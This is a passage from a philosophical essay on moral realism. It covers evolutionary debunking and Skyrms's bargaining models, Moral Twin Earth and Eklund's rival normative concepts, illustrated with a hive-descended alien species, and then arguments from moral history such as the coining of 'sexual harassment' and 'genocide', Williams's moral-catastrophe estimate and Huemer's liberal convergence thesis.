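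The philosopher William FitzPatrick adds that people can train their moral faculties through reflection to respond to the truth, even though those faculties did not evolve to do so. Bogardus thinks this is as hopeless as expecting a brain in a vat to discover its situation by thinking hard. But the comparison assumes that every input is misleading, which the evolutionary evidence was supposed to show. That evidence seems strong enough to justify suspicion of feelings that obviously served reproduction, such as favouritism towards kin. It is much weaker for the judgments of someone who has spent years thinking about, say, what we owe to animals.

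### Would evolved moralities differ?

The Argument from Symmetry also depends on how easily different moralities could have evolved. If natural selection tends to produce much the same morality in any intelligent social species, most of our possible counterparts would agree with us.

Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* starts with two people who have to divide a cake to which neither has a special claim. Each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each person gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Members of a population meet at random and play this game, and the demands that earn more cake become more common through inheritance or imitation.

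When everybody demands half, everybody gets half. Someone who asks for less gets less, and someone who asks for more gets nothing, so equal division is stable. But a population split evenly between people who demand 1/3 and people who demand 2/3 is stable too. The table shows what each demand earns there, including a newcomer's demand for half.

| Demand | Meeting someone who demands 1/3 | Meeting someone who demands 2/3 | Average |
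|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The modest and the greedy do equally well, so neither displaces the other, and the fair newcomer does worse than both. Everyone in this population would be better off if they all demanded half, but nobody can bring that about by changing alone. The same happens with other unequal demands. If two thirds of the population demand 40% and one third demand 60%, both groups average 40% of the cake, and a newcomer who demands half averages only 33%.

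In Skyrms's simulations of how fairness evolves, with a cake of ten slices and random starting populations, equal division took over about 62% of the time. Most of the other runs ended with a mixture of people demanding four slices and people demanding six. Skyrms says that at this point the model is not an impressive explanation of egalitarian norms.

The result changes if people tend to meet others like themselves. Suppose people always meet their own type in a fifth of encounters and meet at random in the rest. The greedy now meet each other more often, so the unfair mixture settles at 62.5% modest and 37.5% greedy, and both types still average 1/3. A few newcomers who demand half meet each other a fifth of the time and modest people half of the time. They get half the cake in both cases, so they average 0.35. This is more than 1/3, so their numbers grow. By the same calculation, fair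 newcomers can spread in this mixture whenever people are certain to meet their own type in more than a sixth of encounters. Skyrms likewise finds that a small amount of this correlation leaves equal division as the only outcome, and calls the result perhaps "the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice.

That caution is appropriate, because it is unclear why people would tend to meet others like themselves. Relatives may live close together, and fair people may seek each other out, but greedy people do best when they avoid each other and find modest partners.

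Nothing in the model is specific to mammals, so it gives some reason to expect aliens to share equally, at least when neither side has a special claim. Members of a termite colony with castes would rarely be in that situation. The model also describes what creatures demand, not whether they think greed is wrong. Because equal division would spread whether or not it is morally required, Street could use the result as an example of her adaptive link account.

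Similar pressures might shape more than bargaining. Wilson considers whether there is only one biological route to civilisation, so that every civilised species is roughly like us, with a large brain, communication mainly by sight and sound, and a mammal-like social life. He says we might then be able to derive universal ethical premises from an empirical study, but he very much doubts it.

The historian of science Robert Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, argues that a radically different moral system is impossible, and that we can't even coherently conceive of one. Like Darwin, he thinks our moral system comes from an evolved capacity, but he also thinks our moral judgments are objective and bind everyone. His earlier article (Richards 1986) helps explain how he could hold both views. In it, he argues that humans have evolved a rule of practical reasoning by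 which they move from "this enhances the community good" to "I ought to do it". If following this rule is part of what makes reasoning moral, every species with a morality must follow it.

Darwin's bees would then differ from us less than they seem to. Frances Power Cobbe complained that they turned the principles of social duty upside down, but Darwin answered that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. On this reading, they share our principle and apply it to a different way of life. A bee who thinks that bees should kill their brothers doesn't contradict a human who thinks that humans shouldn't kill theirs, so she isn't one of the disagreeing counterparts that the Argument from Symmetry requires.

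But Richards may get this agreement only by definition. If a code has to serve the community good to count as moral, then every moral code serves it, and we learn nothing about which codes could evolve. The rule also leaves open who belongs to the community and what is good for it, so Wilson's termites could accept it and still regard personal rights as evil. Ruse and Wilson have the opposite problem. They say that the ethical code of one species can't be translated into that of another, but if so, it is hard to see why they call the aliens' code a moral one. Whether alien moral words could mean what ours do is a separate question.

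### What contact with a real species would show

In *The ethics of ET*, Mulgan argues that even finding simple life elsewhere would be some evidence for non-naturalism. If life is common, it is puzzling that we see no sign of civilisations that have spread across the galaxy. Perhaps every species that could spread chooses not to. Species with different histories would need a shared motive for this choice, and Mulgan suggests that they might all discover objective values that any mind with enough understanding finds compelling. These might be values that many humans reject, such as contemplating the universe without imposing on it.

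He claims only that the discovery would raise the probability of non-naturalism, and the increase would probably be small. Every species might run into the same technical barrier, or keep quiet for fear of being attacked. Natural selection could easily make a species cautious even if moral truths played no part.

Talking with the visitors would tell us more. If they also returned favours and divided spoils equally, this would be weak evidence for realism, because Skyrms's model gives some reason to expect it even if realism is false. Agreement among human societies is even harder to interpret, since they have a common ancestry. It would be more striking if both species had independently come to believe something that did nothing for their reproduction, such as that they should spare animals that are useless to them. Street could explain this by saying that both species had extended their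 sympathies consistently. But Sidgwick's prediction about the superior bee would look more plausible than it does now, and both realists and Kantian constructivists could count that in their favour.

If the visitors disagreed with us, we would first have to rule out differences in circumstances, as with the bees, and factual mistakes on either side. If a disagreement about how humans should treat each other remained, realism could still be true, since one species might be wrong. But the counterparts in the Argument from Symmetry would no longer be hypothetical, and both species would have reason to be less confident.

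Veth is a slightly different case because no human had considered whether it was wrong before the visitors arrived. We had simply assumed that nothing was wrong. The visitors' way of forming moral judgments might still be unreliable, but humans would have no considered judgment about veth to weigh against theirs.

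## Whether two species would be talking about the same thing

If the visitors criticise and forbid veth with a word of their own, "wrong" is the obvious translation, but it could be mistaken. If their word refers to some other property, they may have said something true that no human has any reason to deny, and humans who answer that nothing is wrong with their own funerals may also be right. Donald Davidson doubted that anything humans could not translate would count as a language, but a dictionary that is reliable about every other word could still mistranslate this one.

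### Water and Moral Twin Earth

On a causal theory of reference, a word refers to whatever its use is causally linked to in the right way, even if speakers can't describe that thing correctly. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains the theory with a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Its inhabitants drink the liquid and call it "water". Most people judge that "water" refers to XYZ in their language and to H2O in ours, because those are the substances the two communities have been responding to. So if an Earthling says that a glass of XYZ isn't water and a Twin Earthling says that it is, they don't disagree, and they would have no reason to keep arguing once they learned the chemistry.

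Boyd treats moral words in a similar way. In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a parallel case, Moral Twin Earth, to show that this is a mistake. Its inhabitants use "good" and "right" to assess actions and institutions, usually do what they call right, and give these judgments special weight when they decide what to do. A visitor from Earth would readily translate the words as moral words. But suppose Earthlings tend to call an act good when it maximises overall happiness, whereas Twin Earthlings tend to call an act good when they could will it as a universal law. Different properties then regulate the two uses of "good".

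Suppose that killing an innocent person would save many others. The Earthling says that the killing would be good, and the Twin Earthling says that it would not. The causal theory implies that they are talking past each other, as in the case of water. Horgan and Timmons think that they clearly disagree. Even if each learned exactly which property regulates the other's word, they would still disagree about whether to kill the person. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the causal theory is false of moral words, and that this is a problem for naturalists who rely on it.

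If they are right, the visitors' word for "wrong" could still be about wrongness even if very different acts had shaped its use, provided that it plays the same role in their lives as our word does in ours.

Some critics deny that the two communities really disagree. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, these critics think that readers with the contrary intuition overlook hidden details of the case or don't know enough to judge it. The paper argues, however, that Horgan and Timmons's case survives this attack. *Moore on Twin Earth* argues that Horgan and Timmons haven't described the case fully, and that once somebody fills in the details, the twins either agree with us or aren't making moral judgments at all.

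Väyrynen instead replies that Boyd's theory is more complex than the one Horgan and Timmons attack. Boyd says that a word refers to a property only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. At least some speakers have to be fairly good at finding out about the property. So if further reasoning brings the two communities' uses of "good" together, and not by a fluke, they were probably talking about one property all along and had rival theories of it. Boyd thinks that Newton's followers were likewise talking about mass all along, despite being badly wrong about space and time. If the two uses never converge, even without bias or bad luck, the communities must differ in how they use the word, in the beliefs they started with, or in how they reason. Väyrynen argues that it is then no longer obvious that they are talking about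 the same thing.

This seems a fair defence of Boyd, and it suggests that translators could watch whether the visitors and humans come to agree more on older topics, such as promises or the treatment of animals, as each learns what the other knows. But it allows that the two might never converge, and that each might get steadily better at tracking a different property.

### "Ought" and "ought*"

Matti Eklund takes up that possibility in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). A word's normative role is the part it plays in guiding choice, advice and criticism. The role of "ought", according to Lau's *How to choose normative concepts* (2022), is that people who judge that they ought to do something are typically motivated to do it, approve of others who do it, and blame those who don't. Eklund imagines a scenario, which he calls Alternative, in which a community's words have the same normative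 roles as our "good", "right" and "ought" but are true of different things. Horgan and Timmons used a similar case to argue that the two communities' words have the same reference, and Eklund asks what would follow if they didn't.

Suppose that the visitors descend from something like Darwin's hive-bees, and write "ought\*" for their word. A visitor who concludes that she ought\* to do something usually does it, and she feels guilty if she doesn't. But "ought\*" is true of whatever gives the hive the best chance of surviving. One winter a hive of 1,000 runs short of food. If they all share the food, they will all live until spring, but they will be too weak to raise many young, and the hive will have a 20% chance of dying out in the next generation. If the hive drives out its 100 oldest workers, they will freeze, but the risk will fall to 5%. The hive therefore ought\* to drive them out.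 Let us assume that in our sense it ought to share the food.

Both claims are true. The two species agree about the deaths and the odds, and a human who has learned the visitors' language can say without contradiction that the hive ought to share the food and ought\* not to. The bees in Richards's account applied our own principle to a different way of life, but here both species judge the same hive in the same winter. The truth about what the hive ought\* to do is also stance-independent enough for any realist, because the odds don't depend on how anyone feels about them. Yet if a human and a visitor were jointly in charge of the hive that night, one would try to open the door while the other tried to hold it shut.

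Many differences of this kind are harmless. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, gives the example of crazyhouse, a chess variant with its own rules about which moves are legal. Nobody playing ordinary chess should worry that a move would be illegal in crazyhouse. Etiquette also varies from place to place without troubling anyone much. But "ought" seems to have an authority that the rules of chess lack, so somebody who learns that the visitors have a rival to "ought" may well want to know which of the two to follow.

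### A question that is hard to ask

This person's question is hard to state. If she asks which concept she ought to use, the answer is presumably "ought". But a visitor can say, just as truly, that she ought\* to use "ought\*". Each answer relies on the concept it supports, so neither helps her choose. Asking which concept is *better*, or which she has more *reason* to use, raises the same problem, because the visitors also have "better\*" and "reason\*".

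She could ask a purely descriptive question, such as which word is older or easier to apply. Such questions have answers, but they aren't what she wanted to know, since an older word might be a worse guide to life. Eklund concludes in *Reply to Critics* that if such alternatives exist, either there is no further question about which concepts are the right ones, or there is one that nobody can express. Neither option is attractive. If there is no further question, people can only choose between the concepts arbitrarily, and if nobody can express the question, it is doubtful that anybody can think it.

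McPherson calls the situation an "alarming symmetry", though not every realist has to be alarmed. A realist can hold that there are objective truths about what we ought to do, and others about what we ought\* to do, and that this is all there is to say. Eklund suspects that this may be his own view. The symmetry is a problem for what he calls an ardent realist, who thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. Many defenders of robust realism probably want this too, but stance-independence alone doesn't provide it. The moral fixed points don't provide it either, because a visitor who rejects one may be using a different concept.

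If there *is* a further question, humans could be ignorant in an unusually deep way. McPherson points out in a review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* that all our normative beliefs might be true, and we might act on all of them, yet still get something important wrong. Our mistake would be to guide our lives by "ought" at all, even if we always applied it correctly, and more careful moral reasoning in our own terms would never reveal this. Perhaps only a message from another species could make people suspect it.

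### Whether a word's role fixes what it refers to

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to deny that "ought\*" is possible, by arguing that "ought" works like "and". Anyone who uses "and" correctly will infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, and will infer each of P and Q from "P and Q". Many philosophers think that these rules settle what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence, so a foreign word that obeyed the same rules would have to mean the same thing. If normative role settles the reference of "ought" in the same way, the hive species cannot have a word that has the same role as "ought" but is true of different acts. At least one of the two species would instead have a false theory of what it ought to do.

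Eklund considers this the ardent realist's best hope but doesn't claim that it succeeds. One difficulty is that the rules for "and" mention which sentences are true, whereas the role of "ought" is mostly a matter of motivation and blame, and it is mysterious how these could select one set of acts. R. M. Hare thought that the role of moral judgments could select one. He held that they prescribe actions, apply to all similar cases and override other considerations, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features.

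But the more detailed the role, the more likely another species' word has a slightly different one. Perhaps the visitors never blame individuals and only correct the hive. Their word would then have a different role and a different reference, so the two species would again be talking about different things, even if every role fixes a reference. Eklund calls this problem an embarrassment of riches.

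Words with the same role might also all have the same reference for a bad reason. Suppose a god decides on a whim that every word with the role of "right" will refer to the same property. "Ought\*" would then be impossible, but nobody would have been given a reason to care about the property the god chose. Eklund compares this to a song that only one person has ever sung. That person's version is the best so far, but it may still be terrible.

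Expressivists might seem better placed, and the philosopher Camil Golub has argued that they can answer Eklund. If the visitors' concept is too unlike ours to compete with it, we can ignore theirs. If it does compete, whether our claims or theirs are true is an ordinary moral question, which we can settle by moral argument, such as by pointing out how cruel it is to let old workers freeze.

Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, replies that moral argument can settle the matter in our favour only if our claims are true and theirs are false, and asks what would make that so. If the world does, any realist could say the same, and expressivism adds nothing. If normative role does, the difficulties about role return. An expressivist could also appeal to the deflationary theory of truth, but then each speaker will call true whatever she approves of, which does not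 show that reality favours anyone's view. Eklund's reply convincingly rebuts the claim that expressivists have a special way to avoid the problem, although many expressivists never wanted to show that reality favours one side.

If a word's role does fix what it refers to, translators would only have to establish that the visitors use their word to guide choice and criticism as humans use "wrong". The visitors' claim that veth is wrong would then contradict what humans have assumed, and at least one species would be mistaken. But the two words' roles would have to match very closely, and they might not if the two species had different emotions.

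### Authority in the properties themselves

McPherson thinks ardent realists are wrong to look to facts about how words refer, because those facts can't make reality favour anything. For example, a connective might work like "and" until a certain date and like "or" afterwards. Its rules could fix its meaning perfectly, but nobody would say that reality favours using it.

McPherson suggests that ardent realists appeal to properties instead. Some properties, if they exist, are *authoritatively* normative, meaning that they have the authority over choice that "ought" is supposed to have. The rules of chess can require a move that etiquette forbids, but it seems to make no sense to suppose that two conflicting relations both have final authority over what to do. So if what the hive ought to do is authoritative, what it ought\* to do is not, and the two are no longer symmetrical.

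Eklund's obvious response is that the visitors' property might be authoritative\*. McPherson answers that if the two properties were perfectly symmetrical, even an all-knowing being could see no reason to follow one rather than the other. No property would then have this kind of authority. This is a familiar form of nihilism that realists already knew they had to answer, and Eklund has given no new argument for it.

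Eklund in turn notes that McPherson, in other work, defines the practical "ought" roughly as what a non-arbitrary choice would require. Eklund reads this as another attempt to let a concept's role fix its reference, which would leave McPherson inside the debate he meant to escape. If something else fixed the reference, such as what causes people to use the word, the word might not pick out an authoritative property.

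McPherson seems right that Eklund has not refuted the claim that one property has authority. But the claim is of little use in a conversation with the visitors. Each species would insist that its own word refers to the authoritative property, and neither could use its moral beliefs as neutral evidence. Humans could not use McPherson's account to work out whether the message about veth was the most important they had ever received or only a report about hives.

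### Representing the property directly

Werner's *Normative concepts and the return to Eden* (2022) looks for a version of the question that is neither trivial nor impossible to state. It adapts David Chalmers's idea of an Eden in which people perceive things exactly as they are. An apple there has the very redness that people see, not merely a disposition to cause red experiences, and seeing the apple acquaints them directly with that redness. Werner calls a representation *edenic* to the extent that it mirrors the quality and structure of what it represents.

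Someone who sees a child drowning may experience the situation as demanding that she help. If helping really has a property with that demanding character, her experience shows her what the property is like, much as Edenic vision shows what redness is like. Someone who has learned both "ought" and "ought\*" can ask which word, if either, goes with an experience that shows what its property is like. She doesn't have to use "ought" to ask this, and the answer may not favour her own side.

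This is probably the best account of what she wanted to know, but it may not help her find out. A visitor at the hive door may feel just as strongly that the situation demands expelling the old workers. If the two experiences are alike and only one mirrors a real demand, neither the human nor the visitor can tell from the experience which one does. Eklund could also ask why mirroring should matter to someone deciding how to act, since it sounds like another descriptive feature.

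On Werner's approach, defining "veth" would be a poor way to convey what is wrong with it. It would be better for humans to have the experience the visitors have when they see it, if human minds are capable of it.

### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding what to do

As his reply to Street suggests, Timothy Williamson is much less worried that two communities might use "good" for different properties. His *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021) argues that properties are so plentiful that any meaningful predicate, however odd, stands for one. This includes "is wrong", so moral realism is easy to establish. On such a view, what the hive ought\* to do is as real as what it ought to do. *Good as Usual* (2025) adds that the two communities may still disagree about whose distinction is more *natural*. A natural distinction follows real divisions in the world, as "is an electron" does and "is an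 electron or a teapot" does not. Naturalness is an advantage in a scientific term, so perhaps one species' moral vocabulary could also be superior in this way.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts nearly all of this but thinks it misses the difficulty, which is about action, not truth or reference. Suppose a traveller knows everything about what we ought to do and what we ought\* to do. She still has to act, and can ask which to do. G. E. Moore argued that whatever description an act satisfies, it remains an open question whether the act is good. Clarke-Doane claims that there is a similar gap between knowing that one ought to do something and deciding to do it. Even if every possible community, including the visitors', used "ought" for the same property, the traveller could still ask whether to be guided by some other property instead.

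Appealing to naturalness does not solve this problem. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. The foods one community likes all contain a certain chemical element, so its word happens to pick out a more fundamental property. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. If "natural" instead means that we ought to be guided by the property, the visitors can say that theirs is natural\*.

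A realist might insist that knowing what one ought to do just *is* having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks whether this is meant as a statement of fact. If it is, then knowing what one ought\* to do settles\* the matter, and the traveller can still ask whether to settle it or settle\* it. If it isn't, then something other than knowledge, such as a commitment or an intention, ends deliberation. An intention can do this because only one of the conflicting actions can be carried out. The hive, for example, cannot both share all its food with the old workers and turn them out.

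*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) had already proposed a similar compromise, combining naturalist realism about moral judgments with expressivism about the last "ought" before action. On this view, the two communities could state different truths and still conflict, because they are deciding on incompatible actions.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that people need normative knowledge to decide what to do. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child is in danger and that she can reach him. She doesn't also have to check that it would be good to help. If this is right, the visitors could tell us everything that matters about veth without using moral words, by describing what it does and to whom. This is plausible for ordinary harms but less so for veth, because the anthropologists had already examined the funerals and the rice without finding anything that moved them.

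Lau thinks that Clarke-Doane goes too far in denying that facts can settle what to do. If someone craving ice cream learns that there is some in the fridge, she stops deliberating and goes to get it. Likewise, a virtuous person who learns that an act is right simply does it. But these facts settle the matter because of what each person already wants, so an ardent realist gains little from them. Facts about the hive's survival will settle what to do just as quickly for a visitor who cares about the hive.

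The realist could reply that action has a built-in aim, as belief arguably aims at truth, and that this aim determines which concepts are right for every agent. Lau lists six rival accounts of the aim, including self-understanding and overcoming challenges, and sees no agreement among their defenders. Even if they agreed, the aim might have nothing to do with which concepts reality favours. David Enoch has also objected that someone could ask why she should perform actions, which have this aim, instead of doing something very similar that lacks it.

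As Lau says, none of this refutes ardent realism, and it may set too high a standard. Every argument relies on something it does not prove. A logical argument cannot persuade someone who rejects the most basic rules of logic, but few people stop trusting logic for that reason. Clarke-Doane's traveller may be in a similar position. She can always ask one more question, but that does not show that her knowledge of what she ought to do is worthless.

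Lau suggests two positions for someone still drawn to realism. One is to keep believing that our concepts are the privileged ones, as long as they seem coherent and have a respectable history, but to stop trying to prove it from a neutral standpoint. Humans would then judge the report about veth by human standards, and the visitors could reasonably judge any human complaint about the freezing workers by their own. The other is to accept that what people ought to do depends partly on their perspective. Veth might then be wrong from the visitors' perspective and innocent from ours, and the two species would have to negotiate about the funerals.

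## Whether the history of morality is a history of discovery

Humans can see from their own history that they have been badly wrong about morality. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves, and medieval courts could put people to death for stealing cabbages. Hardly anyone now defends either practice. If people gave them up because they discovered a moral truth, there may be more to discover. But moral views can also change because somebody gains from the change or because fashions shift.

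Philosophers have drawn two arguments from this history. The first is that people in the past failed to notice some things, so people today are missing things too. The second is that liberal values have spread around the world, so humans have been discovering moral truths, however slowly.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

Suppose children who often play violent video games also fight more in the playground. Perhaps the games make them aggressive, or aggressive children like the games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* adds that something else, such as being bullied, might cause both the gaming and the fighting. A researcher who had thought of only the first two explanations and ruled one out could wrongly conclude that the other was true.

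The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have often been in this researcher's position. Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, describes one of Stanford's main cases. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body produces tiny particles, which collect in the egg or sperm and carry that part's features to the child. On this theory, a mother's nose helps cause her daughter's. In 1875 Francis Galton suggested instead that both noses grow from hereditary material that passes down the family and doesn't come from anybody's nose. Galton's idea explained the facts about inheritance equally well and is closer to modern genetics. Stanford finds no sign that Darwin had ever considered it.

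An older argument against trusting science starts from the many successful theories that turned out to be false. Scientists can reply that their present theories are much better. This doesn't answer Stanford's induction, which is about theorists rather than theories, as Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) explain in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes Stanford as saying that human minds are "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious alternatives. Better theories don't show that scientists have become better at thinking of all these alternatives.

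A moral version of the argument might go like this:

1. People in the past repeatedly failed to think of moral ideas that their successors came to accept.
2. They already had whatever they needed to see the merits of those ideas.
3. People today are not much better at thinking of alternatives.
4. So there are probably moral ideas that people today would accept if somebody thought of them.

The conclusion is about what people would accept, whereas a realist wants to know what is true. Scientists have some protection against accepting a false theory, because they usually expect a new theory to make accurate predictions. A society can adopt a new moral idea that has passed no test of that kind.

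In one respect the argument works better for ethics than for science. The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to Stanford that physicists gave up Newton's mechanics partly because of new findings, so earlier physicists could not have seen the merits of Einstein's. This objection has less force in the case of slavery, because a Roman master could find out that his slaves were miserable without any new instrument.

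The analogy is weakest in claiming that nobody had thought of the better idea. Aristotle mentions people who considered slavery unjust, and the fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa denounced slaveholding. People had conceived of the alternative to slavery more than two thousand years before most countries adopted it, but they mostly ignored it. That failing is different from the one in Darwin's case. Slavery, the standard example of moral blindness, is therefore a poor example of an unconceived moral truth, and the argument needs cases in which people lacked a concept.

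### Carmita Wood and Raphael Lemkin

Miranda Fricker describes such a case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Carmita Wood worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University, where a senior professor would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. After a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started using the stairs, developed pains in her back and neck, asked for a transfer without success, and resigned in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an investigator asked why she had left. Wood didn't know how to describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal, and the state rejected her claim.

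Wood took her story to Lin Farley, who was teaching a seminar on women and work at Cornell. The women there found that nearly all of them had had similar experiences and had told nobody. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but wanted a term that would cover subtle, persistent behaviour as well as blatant behaviour. Somebody suggested "sexual harassment", and everybody agreed at once.

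Fricker calls the earlier lack of a term a hermeneutical gap, a gap in the concepts a society shares for making sense of experience. She considers it an injustice and not just bad luck, because women had little influence in the professions that produce such concepts, including law and journalism. The professor also lacked the concept, but he benefited from its absence.

It is less clear that Wood and the others discovered a new moral truth, since nobody needed a new concept to see that forcing a kiss on a secretary is wrong. In 1874 Louisa May Alcott published an account of working as a servant for a man who made unwanted advances and gave her the heaviest chores when she objected. She plainly thought he had behaved badly. The philosopher Rebecca Mason has objected to Fricker that women like Wood understood their treatment well enough, even though other people did not.

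The new concept did change people's verdicts on milder behaviour. When people judged each incident separately, a remark or a hand on the shoulder could pass for clumsy flirting. Once women compared their experiences, they could see that such incidents were driving many of them out of their jobs. In 1979 the lawyer Catharine MacKinnon argued that this was a form of sex discrimination, and the US Supreme Court agreed in 1986. But the principle that employers should not treat women worse than men was older than the concept. The women needed the new concept to find an important new application of that principle.

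"Genocide" is a harder case. In 1941 Winston Churchill called German massacres in the Soviet Union "a crime without a name". Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who had escaped to the United States, named it in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). He combined the Greek *genos* (race or tribe) with a Latin ending meaning killing. By "genocide" he meant a coordinated plan to destroy a national or ethnic group, which might include suppressing its language and religion as well as murdering its members.

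People had condemned the mass killing of groups before Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944. In 1915 Britain, France and Russia called the massacres of Armenians crimes against humanity and civilisation. Lemkin himself had been working on the concept for years, and in 1933 he proposed outlawing a similar crime, which he called "barbarity". The most that could have been new in 1944 is the claim that destroying a group is a further wrong, beyond the wrongs to its members.

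Suppose that one regime murders 100,000 people picked at random, and another murders all 100,000 members of a small nation, whose language and songs die with them. Lemkin's view implies that the second regime has done something worse. Hersch Lauterpacht, the lawyer who did most to establish "crimes against humanity" as a legal category, wanted the law to protect individuals, and worried that a crime defined by groups would encourage people to think in terms of groups. If Lemkin was right, he clearly expressed a moral truth that was missing from the law, though earlier people who mourned a vanished nation may have felt it. If destroying a nation adds no further wrong to the murders, he gave a very useful name to a wrong that was already known. The United Nations adopted a convention against genocide in 1948, but a treaty can't settle which description is correct.

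Both words pass the rough test for "veth". Someone who has never heard them can learn what they mean in a few minutes and then classify new cases fairly well. So these gaps were shallow, even though they did a great deal of harm. But these examples don't show that all gaps are shallow, because people can give examples only of gaps that somebody has filled. Any moral concepts that are extremely hard to acquire are the least likely to appear in the history books.

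Wood's case also bears on how much comfort people should take from being unable to think of any serious moral alternatives. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, replies to Stanford that the risk of an unconceived rival depends on social and historical facts, including how a scientific community is organised and how long a theory has been around. If many people have looked hard for a rival and found none, there may well be none. Ethics has age in its favour, but it does badly by this standard once we consider who did the looking. For most of its history, women, slaves and the illiterate poor contributed very little to the written discussion, though they were often the people best placed to notice what was missing.

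### The odds of an unnoticed catastrophe

Evan Williams argues that present-day Westerners are probably taking part in a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He uses the term for serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. Serious means closer to killing or enslaving people than to insulting them, and large-scale means something like a million victims a year.

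One of Williams's arguments is inductive. Nearly every other society has committed terrible wrongs, and many of the people who committed them seem to have been sincere. The Romans thought they were civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they went on crucifying and enslaving people. Philosophical Disquisitions considers the objection that humans may now understand morality completely, unlike in the past. Williams answers that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

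His other argument doesn't depend on history. If you are 95% confident that abortion isn't a moral catastrophe, 95% confident that the treatment of prisoners isn't one, and so on for 15 independent issues, your confidence that none of them is a catastrophe should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. You should therefore think it slightly more likely than not that at least one is.

The answer depends heavily on how the 15 possible mistakes are related. If they exclude each other, the chance that one of them is real rises to 75%. If they are all real or all unreal together, it is only 5%. Williams points out that some do exclude each other, since a country can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But others are linked. If animals turned out not to matter morally, for example, worries about farming, fishing and animal experiments would all disappear. So 46% is only a rough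 guide, although the mistakes would have to overlap a lot to make the danger negligible.

Williams concludes that societies should treat moral inquiry as urgent and keep enough money and flexibility in reserve to change course when they find their mistake. This seems sensible, but his argument gives little support to the idea of an *unconceived* moral truth. Nearly everything on his list is already a familiar controversy. He also counts catastrophes that come from false factual beliefs, such as beliefs about what pigs can feel, together with those that come from false moral beliefs. Adding a sixteenth item at the same odds, for a wrong nobody has raised yet, would only lower the 46% to 44%.

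### Huemer's argument from convergence

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the history of moral error. He argues that humanity has been converging on liberalism, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. This definition is broad enough to include nearly every moral philosopher working today. The table gives some of his evidence.

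| Practice | In the past | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | In societies without states, 10–30% of all deaths; in Europe around 1300, about 35 murders a year per 100,000 people | About 3 murders a year per 100,000 people in Europe |
| Torture | An accepted way to investigate suspected witches | Abolished throughout Europe and most of the world over four centuries |
| Execution | A penalty for gossip or for picking up sticks on the Sabbath | Unthinkable for such offences |
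| Slavery | Accepted in many societies, and regulated in the Bible | Illegal in every country |
| Voting | No genuine democracies in 1800, and later ones that excluded women | Democracy in about half of all countries; women's suffrage spreading from around 1920 |

Huemer thinks that neither biology nor culture explains these changes well. They happened far too fast for natural selection, and there is no reason to believe that American racists began to have fewer children in the 1960s. Saying that cultures changed only raises the question of why so many of them changed in the same direction. The changes also fit together, since opposition to slavery, torture and conquest looks like a single outlook. A society might instead have adopted views with nothing in common, such as that fetuses have rights, that pleasure is good and that people may break promises.

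Huemer's own explanation is that liberalism is true and that humans are slightly better than chance at seeing this. In every age a few people are less biased than their neighbours, but even they get only a little closer to the truth. John Locke, for example, argued that states should tolerate different religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, it was easier for someone to extend toleration further. Huemer adds that reformers tend to win because they are generally more rational than their opponents and have more influence.

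He argues that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, we could have predicted from the injustice of slavery that people would probably abolish it. He doesn't claim that the injustice pushed anybody into abolishing it.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and the account of reformers doesn't fully support that claim. Francis Galton was intelligent, influential and far ahead of Darwin on heredity. He also coined the word "eugenics", and the reformers who took up his cause persuaded dozens of American states to sterilise people they considered unfit. Huemer can say that this was a detour. But if clever and influential people can lead a society either way, their cleverness and influence don't explain why the long-term trend has been liberal.

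### Explanations that leave out moral truth

In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that something like the trend Huemer describes has occurred. He thinks it is less robust, however, because slavery persists despite laws against it, the twentieth century had two world wars, and some countries have recently become less liberal. His main objection is that Huemer treats the changes as more independent than they were.

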